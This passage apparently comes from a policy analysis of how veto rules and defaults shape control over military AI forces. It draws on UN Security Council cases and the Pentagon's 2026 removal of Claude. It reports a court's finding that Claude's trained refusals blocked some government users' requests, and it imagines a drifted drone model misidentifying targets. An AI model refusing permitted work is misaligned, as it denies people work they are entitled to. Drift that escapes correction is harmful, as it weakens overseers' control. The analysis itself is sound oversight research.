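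Congress has had more success when it attached limits to money the president needed. In 1973 Nixon vetoed a bill that would have stopped the bombing of Cambodia immediately. Congress then put an August 15 cutoff into funding bills the government needed to keep operating, and he signed them. After the Yemen veto of 2019, the same coalition put limits on certain activities into later defense acts, which Trump accepted. A could use the same tactic on C by combining a repair that C wants with lower readiness.

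Something similar may soon happen with Iran. Leading Republicans, Democrats and White House officials are discussing limits on funding for operations there in exchange for tens of billions more for the Pentagon, according to Political Wire's *Top Republicans Eye a Deal to Restrict Iran War Funding* (2026), which quotes CNN. Temporary government funding runs out on December 11. If the deal passes, Congress will have limited the operations by refusing money after nine months of war powers votes failed to do so, though slowly and at a high price.

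Finucane and Bridgeman want to make the refusal automatic. They support two bipartisan bills that would bar spending on any non-defensive operation Congress has not authorized and shorten the limit on defensive operations from 60 days to 20. Congress would not have to vote to stop an operation, and officials who kept paying for it would break the law. Neither bill has received a vote. A president would have strong reason to veto either bill, so their best chance might come shortly before an election that either party could win.

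An automatic funding cutoff would work better on some AI forces than on others. Drones that a ministry already owns and runs on its own computers may cost little to keep on patrol, so a legislature that stopped paying would mainly prevent repairs and replacements. A force that depends on a supplier's cloud model could stop working soon after payments end. When no soldiers are at risk, a legislature would also find it easier to refuse the money, but fewer voters might ask it to.

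## United Nations measures that last until ended, and forces that lapse unless renewed

Deadlock over new funding makes a war harder to continue, while deadlock over a withdrawal order lets it continue. The same contrast is easier to study in the United Nations Security Council, because the same five countries have held vetoes there for decades, while some of the Council's measures have no end date and others lapse unless the Council renews them.

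The Council has fifteen members. A resolution passes if at least nine vote for it and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. An abstention is not a veto. Comparing measures that last until ended with forces that lapse unless renewed comes close to holding the veto players constant while the default varies, although governments' aims change over the years and the Council itself chooses the default for each measure.

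### The reverse veto

A veto normally lets one permanent member stop the Security Council from acting. But if the Council has adopted a measure with no end date, ending it takes another resolution. One permanent member can veto that resolution and keep the measure in force, even if the other fourteen members want to end it. The legal scholar David Caron called this power the "reverse veto" in his 1993 article *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council*.

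The reverse veto gives a permanent member the same power that C had over the drone fleet once the fleet had drifted. Caron suggested that the Council include in the original resolution a time limit or a different voting rule for ending the measure. A member that expects a reverse veto to be used against its wishes has good reason to insist on one of these provisions, or to refuse the measure altogether.

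### Thirteen years of sanctions on Iraq

On August 6, 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq and set no end date. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991. In April, the Council kept the embargo but attached new conditions in Resolution 687. The ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The Council also had to review the ban on imports every sixty days.

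If the members disagreed at the end of a sixty-day review, the embargo stayed in place, whereas a sunset clause would have ended it. Principals who promise each other regular reviews of an AI force should probably settle what happens when a review ends in disagreement, since otherwise the review changes nothing.

By the mid-1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease or end the sanctions. Iraq owed Russia and France billions of dollars and was offering their companies oil contracts, so their motives were partly commercial. The United States refused, with British support. American officials had said since 1991 that sanctions should stay while Saddam Hussein held power, although Resolution 687 did not require his removal. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright publicly rejected the view that disarmament alone should end the sanctions. The embargo's purpose had shifted toward what one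 principal, the United States, wanted, without a Council vote on the change.

The Council did pass some partial changes. In 1991 it offered to let Iraq sell a limited amount of oil to pay for food and medicine, but Iraq rejected the terms. Iraq accepted a larger offer in 1996, and the first food arrived in March 1997. The Council raised the limit on oil sales in 1998 and removed it in 1999. In 2002 it simplified its checks on civilian imports.

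These changes fit Tsebelis's spatial model. France, Russia and China preferred more trade to less, and the United States and Britain preferred a milder embargo to one that was losing international support. Lifting the embargo outright was outside the winset. The partial relief may have prolonged the remaining sanctions, because it weakened the humanitarian case for ending them entirely. Fixing the most embarrassing fault in an AI force could likewise prolong the remaining faults by weakening the case for correcting them.

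The committee that ran the sanctions worked by consensus, so any of its fifteen members could put an import contract on hold. It therefore had more veto players than the Council, and a shipment of water pumps could need the consent of more governments than a decision to end the embargo. By 2002, members had placed holds on about $5 billion worth of goods, and most of the holds were American.

How much harm the delay caused is still disputed. Two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian program in Iraq resigned in protest, in 1998 and 2000. A 1999 survey by UNICEF and the Iraqi government implied that about half a million more young children had died than would have if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) reviews later surveys that found no comparable rise and concludes that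 the Iraqi government manipulated the earlier figures. The embargo did impoverish ordinary Iraqis, though their government made this worse by refusing oil sales for five years.

The sanctions also outlasted much of the danger they were meant to remove. American inspectors reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had no significant stockpiles. But Iraq had obstructed earlier inspectors, so other governments could reasonably doubt that it had disarmed. The 2004 report also concluded that Saddam wanted to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, which makes the American veto easier to defend than its critics usually allow. The permanent members were arguing over ambiguous evidence, and each had a motive to favor one reading of it.

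After the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, the positions reversed. The United States wanted the sanctions lifted so that Iraq could sell its oil. Russia at first insisted that UN inspectors confirm Iraq's disarmament before the Council lifted anything, which meant it could now use the reverse veto against the United States. On May 22 the Council voted 14 to none, with Syria absent, to lift the trade sanctions but keep an arms embargo. The voting rule was the same as in 1990, but the United States wanted a different outcome because Iraq's government had changed.

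The sanctions on Iraq made many members wary of open-ended measures. When the Council banned arms sales to Ethiopia and Eritrea in May 2000, it limited the ban to twelve months. The two countries made peace, and the ban lapsed in 2001 without needing a vote.

### Two missions that a single vote closed

The Council usually authorizes peacekeeping forces for six months or a year at a time. If it can't agree on a renewal, the force has to leave.

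In 1993 the UN sent peacekeepers to Macedonia, a former Yugoslav republic, to stop the region's wars from spreading there. The force had about a thousand troops and was the first that the UN had deployed before any fighting began. In February 1999, when Serbian forces and ethnic Albanian rebels were fighting in neighboring Kosovo, Secretary-General Kofi Annan recommended extending the force's mandate by six months. Thirteen Security Council members voted for the extension and Russia abstained, but China vetoed it. China said that Macedonia was stable and that other regions needed the resources more. Most other governments attributed the veto to Macedonia's recognition of Taiwan a few weeks earlier, which had led China to break off relations.

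The mandate ran out three days after the vote. NATO began bombing Serbia on March 24, and more than 300,000 refugees from Kosovo entered Macedonia that spring. In 2001 ethnic Albanian insurgents fought the Macedonian government. The mission's supporters thought Macedonia had lost neutral observers on its borders just when it needed them. But NATO already had troops there, and a thousand lightly armed peacekeepers could not have stopped the refugees. We can only guess whether they would have prevented the fighting in 2001.

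The UN mission in Georgia had monitored a ceasefire between the government and the breakaway region of Abkhazia since 1993. Russia fought a war with Georgia in August 2008 and then recognized Abkhazia as independent. In June 2009 Western members proposed extending the mission by two weeks to allow more talks. Ten members voted in favor and four abstained. Russia vetoed the draft because it referred to an earlier resolution that affirmed Georgia's territorial integrity, and the mandate expired that night.

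Supporters of the mission warned that civilians in Abkhazia, especially ethnic Georgians near the ceasefire line, would lose the only international observers who could reach them. They were largely right, since Abkhazia and Russia kept out the monitors that the European Union had sent in 2008. However, the mission had only about 130 military observers and had not prevented the 2008 war.

When a force lapses unless its principals agree to renew it, the principal who would lose least if it ended has the strongest bargaining position. China risked little by letting the Macedonian mission end, so it could use its vote to punish Macedonia over Taiwan. Russia would probably have accepted some missions in Georgia, but it preferred no mission to one whose mandate contradicted its recognition of Abkhazia.

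### The force in Lebanon

The United Nations Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) is close to expiring. The Council created it in 1978. After a 2006 war between Israel and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, the Council assigned it to monitor violations of the resolution that had ended the fighting. According to Naharnet's *UNIFIL preparing to leave south Lebanon with still no plan* (2026), Israel considers the mission a failure because Hezbollah built up its weapons while the peacekeepers were there. The peacekeepers say they helped keep the area calm for 17 years.

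UNIFIL's yearly mandate was about to run out in August 2025. The United States, which sided with Israel, could have closed the mission within days by vetoing a renewal. The other members accepted Resolution 2790, which set the mission to end on December 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Lebanon Has No Approved Plan to Replace UN Peacekeepers After 2026*, 2026). They gained sixteen more months in exchange for a closing date that required no further vote from the United States.

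The Lebanese army was supposed to take over in the south. But another war between Israel and Hezbollah began in March 2026, and Israel now occupies large parts of southern Lebanon. About 11,000 people still live in a handful of mostly Christian villages in the occupied area, and they depend on UNIFIL to escort convoys to and from the rest of the country. Even Hezbollah, whose supporters used to attack peacekeepers, now says it would accept UNIFIL or another force under a UN mandate.

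Lebanon asked the Council to extend UNIFIL's mandate. Naharnet's *'Strong support' at UN to extend UNIFIL for limited period* (2026) reports that diplomats described strong but not unanimous support at a closed meeting in August, where the US ambassador did not say yes or no. In November all fifteen members approved a statement supporting UNIFIL. Naharnet's *UN reaffirms support for force in southern Lebanon* (2026) reports that the Council's president declined to comment when a reporter asked whether that included support beyond December 31. Such support does little for a force if its mandate will still lapse by default.

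The principals also disagree about a replacement. US officials have suggested a civilian force or a private defense contractor, but Lebanon opposes a contractor. France is drafting a resolution that would let the peacekeepers keep some of their duties, according to Ali's *France drafting UN resolution to extend some UNIFIL duties, Lebanese PM says* (2026). On December 3 the mandate was still due to expire at the end of the month, according to NEWSru.co.il's *31 декабря мандат миротворческой миссии UNIFIL истекает, и она покинет Ливан* (2026). The 7,500 peacekeepers will start to leave gradually on January 1 unless the Council agrees on something else.

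The members chose the closing date before the new war began. Any sunset clause depends on a forecast of when the force will no longer be needed. If the forecast is wrong, those who want to keep the force need the consent of those who wanted it to end.

### Snapback

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to avoid both problems. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and in return the Council agreed to lift its sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran broke the agreement, Russia or China would veto any new sanctions. Russia and China did not want sanctions that the West could keep in place forever.

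The Council responded with Resolution 2231, adopted unanimously in July 2015. The resolution would expire after ten years, and the Iranian nuclear issue would then leave the Council's agenda. Until then, any country in the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief.

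This procedure, called snapback, reversed the usual default. Those who wanted to keep the sanctions relief had to win a vote, which any permanent member could veto. According to Just Security, no permanent member could block this path to restoring sanctions. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) also calls the procedure a "reverse veto", although Caron's reverse veto keeps an existing measure in force, while snapback restores one that had ended.

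France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on August 28, 2025. They had offered to support an extension of Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with nuclear inspectors, addressed concerns about its stock of enriched uranium and returned to negotiations. Their power to restore sanctions would expire on October 18, which Security Council Report (2025) calls the agreement's "termination day". That deadline probably made them act sooner, because waiting for more talks risked losing their leverage.

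On September 19 the Council voted on a draft that would have continued the relief. Four members supported it, nine opposed it and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin. Both drafts fell well short of the nine votes they needed, so the Western vetoes did not affect the result. The default decided it, because sanctions would return unless the Council voted to continue the relief. If restoring sanctions had required a new resolution, Russia and China could have blocked it even if nine or more members had voted in favor.

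Western governments say the sanctions returned on the night of September 27. A day earlier, Russia's ambassador had told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Iran called any revival of the sanctions "null and void".

Russia accused the three European countries of violating the agreement themselves, and China traced the crisis to the US withdrawal from it in 2018. A document that the United Nations (2025) circulated also makes the critics' procedural objection, that a country has to refer its complaint to the agreement's own dispute process before it notifies the Council. The British representative replied that Resolution 2231 required only a notification. RUSI's *Snapback* supports the Europeans' legal right to act, but predicts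 that the Russian and Chinese rejection will seriously weaken the sanctions in practice.

A similar dispute had arisen in 2020, when the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the agreement. Almost every other member of the Council said that a country outside the agreement could not use snapback, and they carried on as though it had not been triggered. An automatic rule removes the vote on the outcome, but governments can still dispute whether anyone has validly triggered it.

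The returning sanctions had no end date, but the panel of experts meant to monitor them did. The Council never appointed the experts, because that required consensus. On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the panel, which received 11 votes in favor, two against and two abstentions. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) quotes Russia's argument that Resolution 2231 had expired the previous October, so the Council had no legal basis for meeting. The sanctions are still in effect, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), and a Russian veto in 2024 similarly ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea but not the sanctions themselves.

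An AI force could end up with the same mismatch. If its authorization is permanent but the inspection office needs yearly renewal, a principal that likes how the drones have drifted can veto the renewal instead of defending the drones' behavior. After a year or two, nobody else will be able to prove that the drones have changed. It would be safer to give the inspectors' mandate no end date, or to let the force operate only while the inspectors do.

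### An expiry date for an AI force

Suppose the three principals' drone fleet now escorts merchant ships to B's main port, and its authorization lapses each year unless all three renew it. As in the worked example, this puts C under pressure to accept a correction, because C needs A's signature to keep the fleet.

The drawback falls on B. If A has no ships on that route, it loses little by letting the fleet lapse, so it can ask B for a trade concession or a change in an unrelated policy in return for renewing it. B may then accept a badly behaved fleet on A's terms because it cannot do without one. B could reduce A's leverage by keeping some crewed escort ships of its own, but it would then be paying for two forces, and it may have joined to save that money.

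The principals could use a snapback rule instead. Any one of them could file a complaint about a software update, and the operators would restore the previous version unless all three voted within 30 days to keep the update. This would require only a formal complaint, whereas the automatic rollback in the worked example requires an agreed measure of readiness. C could not block the reversal. But A could use the same rule to undo a good update, or threaten to do so whenever it wanted something. Limiting each principal to one complaint a year might help, although a principal could then save its complaint for when the others were most vulnerable.

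Software makes such a rule easier to enforce in one way. Russia could treat the sanctions on Iran as void and go on trading, but C could not ignore an automatic rollback on drones that A and B also control. C could still disconnect its own drones from the shared system before the 30 days were up. A sanctions resolution from 2010 also means the same thing in 2025, but the old targeting model that a rollback restores may not run on newer drones, and an enemy may have learned to deceive it.

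### When withdrawal is unsafe

A lapse does little harm if the force duplicates something else or if its main use is attack. It is dangerous when people depend on the force and have no substitute, as with the villagers who need UNIFIL's convoys. This dependence tends to grow. If the drones work well, B will sell its old escort ships and stop training crews. After five years, a lapse that would once have been an inconvenience could close the port.

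How quickly a force stops operating also matters. UNIFIL will leave gradually, while the mission in Georgia lost its mandate within hours of the vote, although its observers then took several months to withdraw. A supplier could switch off an AI force in seconds, perhaps while some of its drones are escorting a ship under attack. For drones that intercept missiles, even a gap of a few minutes could be disastrous. An enemy can also find out the expiry date and time its actions accordingly.

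The principals therefore need a fallback that keeps some operations running. The drones might continue to escort ships and watch the sea, but fire only when a human officer approves each shot. Offensive patrols would end. Crewed ships would take over any task the drones could not do safely under those limits. Designers of shared controls for AI chips face a similar choice about which rules should apply when governments disagree.

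Such a fallback would have to start without anyone's new consent, because the principals will use it when they cannot agree. The people who run it would need to practice, since officers who have not approved a shot in three years may be too slow or may approve everything. The fallback should also not depend on the part of the system suspected of being faulty. If the model has started to mistake fishing boats for attackers, an officer who sees only the model's description of each boat will make the same mistake.

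The hardest requirement is a political one, that every principal be able to tolerate the fallback. Otherwise, the principal it hurts most can be pressured into accepting almost anything. But if one principal likes the fallback better than any realistic agreement, that principal will refuse every agreement to get it. If A always wanted a human to approve each shot, this version would give A no reason to negotiate. The principals could make the fallback somewhat burdensome for all of them, for example by requiring each to supply officers around the clock. The fallback would still have to be safe enough to run for years, because the principals might not agree any sooner than the Council did over Iraq.

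## Removing Claude from US military systems in 2026

Dependence on a system can keep it in service even when nobody can veto its removal. In February 2026 the Pentagon decided to stop using Anthropic's Claude models. It needed nobody's consent, but the removal took about seven months, and the military reportedly used Claude in a war that began the day after the decision.

Analysts used Claude to sort intelligence, and it ran inside software that helped officers choose targets. It did not operate a force the way the patrol drones' software does. But the military relied on it, so its removal gives some idea of how long withdrawing an AI system can take when only one principal has to agree.

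### The terms in dispute

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. It was the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on the government's classified networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026). The terms of use for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

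That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the talks in detail. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". In January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made a similar clause mandatory in all the department's AI services contracts. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

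The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should limit what the military does, and that a supplier should not add further limits. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said that both restrictions had large gray areas, and that the military could not negotiate each use with the company or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

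Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and described the exceptions as covering "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

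Anthropic had no authority over American forces, so it was not a principal, but it was a veto player over its own contract. The simple spatial model predicts a partial deal. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions and Anthropic had agreed to drop most of them, so both should have preferred the new terms to the old ones. The Pentagon instead insisted that Anthropic drop them all, much as Ganghof's opposition party may reject a bill it mildly prefers to the status quo. It probably did so because it wanted the same clause from every supplier and expected the others to ask for any exceptions Anthropic got.

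### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

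Before Hegseth's deadline, the old terms stayed in force whenever the two sides failed to agree. The deadline replaced that default with one much worse for Anthropic, but the company still refused.

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

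Less than 24 hours later, the military reportedly used Claude as it began its attack on Iran (Sullivan, 2026, *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*). Washington Post sources said Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that was helping to choose and rank targets in Iran (cited in Capital Brief, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*).

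The two sides kept negotiating for a few more days. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". Hegseth had signed the designation the day before, and the Pentagon announced it on March 5.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so on March 9 the company sued in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the designations on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism of the government, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government would probably appeal.

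The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On April 8 it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war. On September 25 they upheld the designation two to one.

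Both designations depended on the phrase "supply chain risk", but the laws define it differently. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the D.C. case covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. A company that openly restricts its own product fits the second, broader definition more easily.

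The courts also disagreed about Anthropic's control over Claude. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or reach, change or shut down a model once the military had it. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions in the contract. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas emphasized the training before delivery. He wrote that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that these refusals had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

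These findings are compatible, because a supplier that cannot alter a running model may still have shaped, months earlier, what that model will refuse to do. The buyer's main protection in that case is its own testing before deployment. Lin noted that the Pentagon never explained why its tests would miss a hidden bias.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former officials, including two former national security advisers, filed a supporting brief a week later. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree to rehear the case,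 because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic under the second law.

### Who could change what

Neither court required the Pentagon to keep Claude. Lin wrote in March that her injunction did not prevent the department from lawfully moving to other suppliers, and she repeated in August that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

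| Change | Who had to agree | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained model | Anthropic, which trains it, and the Pentagon, which tests and approves it | The dispute did not turn on this |
| New terms of use | Anthropic and the Pentagon | They reached no agreement |
| An end to military use | The executive branch alone | The order came in February and use ended by early October |

To change a Claude model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, because engineers cannot patch it like ordinary software. The Pentagon and its cloud providers then test the new model before anyone may use it in operations, so either side could have blocked a new version.

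Congress had no vote on the removal, although members have proposed bills on military AI.

### How long the withdrawal took

News reports give different deadlines for the removal because the Pentagon kept changing the date. Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that in early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, which moved the deadline to September 2. Breaking Defense (2026) then obtained a nearly identical memo from Davies dated April 2, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29. MeriTalk attributes the September date to the president's order, but his six months would also have ended in August.

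Davies's April memo left out the earlier description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply chain risk. She issued it a week after Lin's injunction, so she probably rewrote it to comply. If so, the court case added 27 days to the withdrawal, which the Pentagon planned to finish 214 days after Hegseth's announcement.

Michael said in June that the move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete. On September 10 he said it was about 90 percent complete and that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 5, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that cites the BBC. According to that report, the Pentagon missed its August target because Claude was in several different systems.

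These percentages are rough. Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users, contracts or something else, and he had reason to make the move look smooth. Taken at face value, the percentages show fast progress until June, a slower summer, and a final tenth completed in less than four weeks. That last stretch suggests some offices could have finished earlier but waited for the deadline.

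### Was the delay due to vetoes or dependence?

Nobody outside the executive branch could stop the removal, so vetoes are unlikely to have caused the delay. Anthropic was offering to help with the removal. The courts changed its legal basis and perhaps its deadline, but the Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude.

However, the executive branch was not fully united. On September 3, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. None of these officials is known to have blocked the removal of Claude from any system, so they do not count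 as veto players who could explain the delay.

Civilian agencies were under the same president's order to drop the same supplier, and many stopped using Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon took about seven months. The comparison is imperfect because Trump had given the military extra time, so it had less reason to hurry. But he presumably did so because he expected the military to have more trouble replacing Claude.

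Maven used prompts and workflows that its developers had built with Claude, according to Reuters reporting in ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. A different model may respond differently to the same instructions, so engineers would have had to check the existing prompts and workflows and rewrite some of them. Each replacement also had to pass security tests before it could run on a classified network.

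The order also covered contractors. Pentagon officials had 30 days to notify them, and the contractors had to certify by the deadline that they had complied (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). Contractors then had to check their own suppliers. General Atomics, a drone maker, told its suppliers to review their orders and warned that it might ask them to confirm compliance (*GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic*, 2026).

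Maven complicates this explanation. It probably relied on Claude more heavily than most systems, but by Michael's account it moved off Claude well before the rest. Officials may have given it priority because it mattered most in the war, just as they told commanders to start with systems for nuclear weapons and missile defense. The last tenth may have been many minor uses that were easy to replace but hard to find. If so, the time needed to withdraw an AI system depends on how widely it is used as well as how important it is. A force that has used one model for ten years might take far longer to remove it.

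On this evidence, dependence explains most of the delay and vetoes explain little. Veto player theory would not have predicted a delay of seven months, because it concerns whether players can agree on a change, not how long the change takes once somebody has ordered it.

### Would a malfunction have gone faster?

Anthropic had restricted Claude on purpose and told the Pentagon about the restrictions. Nobody showed that Claude had drifted. Michael warned in the memo justifying the designation that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, but the undisputed evidence before Lin was that a deployed model does not change on its own. The case therefore shows how slowly a military can remove a system, but it is weaker evidence of whether misaligned behavior would persist.

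A real fault might have been dealt with sooner. If Claude had started inventing targets, Anthropic and the Pentagon would both have wanted it fixed, and commanders could have stopped using it for targeting that day without waiting for a replacement. Commanders had no such reason to act quickly on a restriction that covered uses the existing contract had never allowed.

But the Pentagon also called Claude an unacceptable risk and then kept using it in a war. Lin thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. If she is right, officials would probably have acted faster had they believed in the danger. Or they may have worried about Claude but thought that losing it mid-campaign would be worse. In that case, a system with a real fault could also have stayed in service for months, as long as the fault seemed less dangerous than having no system. The public record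 does not show which explanation is right, and both could be true of different officials.

Suppose C, one of the principals that control the drone fleet, privately thinks the drones' targeting software is faulty but needs them to protect a port. C may vote to keep the software and deny the fault, because admitting it would make the vote hard to defend. The other principals would think the dispute was about evidence, when C actually opposed the change because C had no other way to protect the port.

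### Authority to stop, freeze and roll back

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch* responds to the dispute by arguing that the government should secure control of an AI system before deploying it. It argues that for critical missions the government should have the contractual and technical authority to stop a system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one, and continue essential operations if the relationship with the supplier fails.

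The Pentagon already had much of this authority over Claude. It could stop using the model whenever it liked, and it could keep an approved version unchanged because Anthropic could not alter a deployed model. Returning to an earlier version would not have helped, since the same two restrictions had applied from the start. But the Pentagon had no replacement ready.

Rollback is more useful against drift, as in the drone fleet, but it does not help with a fault present in every version. A buyer also needs the legal right to keep running the old version after the supplier has moved to a newer one. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Pentagon had a coherent published strategy for acquiring rights in military AI systems, but made it conflicted by relying on threats and punishment. Such rights would have been easier to settle before the military depended on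 the product.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon for classified work within hours of the ban. If OpenAI keeps control of its safeguards, as it said it would, the Pentagon may have gained broader permission to use the model but lost some of its power to keep the whole system unchanged. A buyer should therefore check who can alter the running system as well as what the contract allows.

### Using several suppliers

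Michael drew a different lesson, telling reporters in September that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals. The department has since moved its classified work to several suppliers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI.

A spare supplier is useful only if its model has passed the security tests and engineers have tried it on the actual work, so signing several contracts is not enough. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and those same three companies, yet by Michael's account it still ended up relying on one model. Lockheed Martin, which said that none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models, expected minimal impact from the ban. That was the company's own forecast, but it fits the view that dependence slowed the Pentagon's withdrawal.

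A supplier's power to refuse a change also depends on whether the buyer can do without its model. When three models can each do the same job, the buyer can drop any one of them, so no supplier has much power. But if one model finds vessels, another identifies them and a third plans the patrol, the force needs all three, and each supplier can hold up the whole system. Tsebelis's rule about alternative procedures and required approvals therefore applies to suppliers too. Interchangeable models could still share a fault if their developers trained them on similar data.

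Competition between suppliers can also weaken safeguards, because a buyer who dislikes a restriction can move to a company that does not insist on it. OpenAI said it had sought protections similar to Anthropic's, and it later had to amend its agreement. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether the restriction was a needless obstacle or a sensible precaution, and whether that competition is good depends on the answer.

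Several principals would also have to agree on a replacement, a difficulty the Pentagon did not face. Suppose the drone fleet is at a readiness of 7, and its model has a fault that makes each principal worse off by 3. Two suppliers offer models without the fault, one with a readiness of 5 and the other with 8.

| Model | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 7 | 5 | 4 |
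| Replacement at 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Replacement at 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

All three principals would be better off with either replacement. But A and B prefer the model at 5 and C prefers the one at 8, so each side has a reason to hold out. The faulty model would stay on patrol until one side conceded.

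## Who must approve a change to an autonomous weapon: the Pentagon directive and the 2026 Senate bill

The order to drop Claude came from the top of the government, so no office below had to agree to it. A repair to a weapon usually starts much lower down, with an operator or engineer who notices a fault, and several offices must approve it before it reaches the field. The main rules on who approves what for American autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

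On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a report from the think tank CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the details below come from the January 2023 text, which may have been replaced.

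### Three approvals before development and three before fielding

The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

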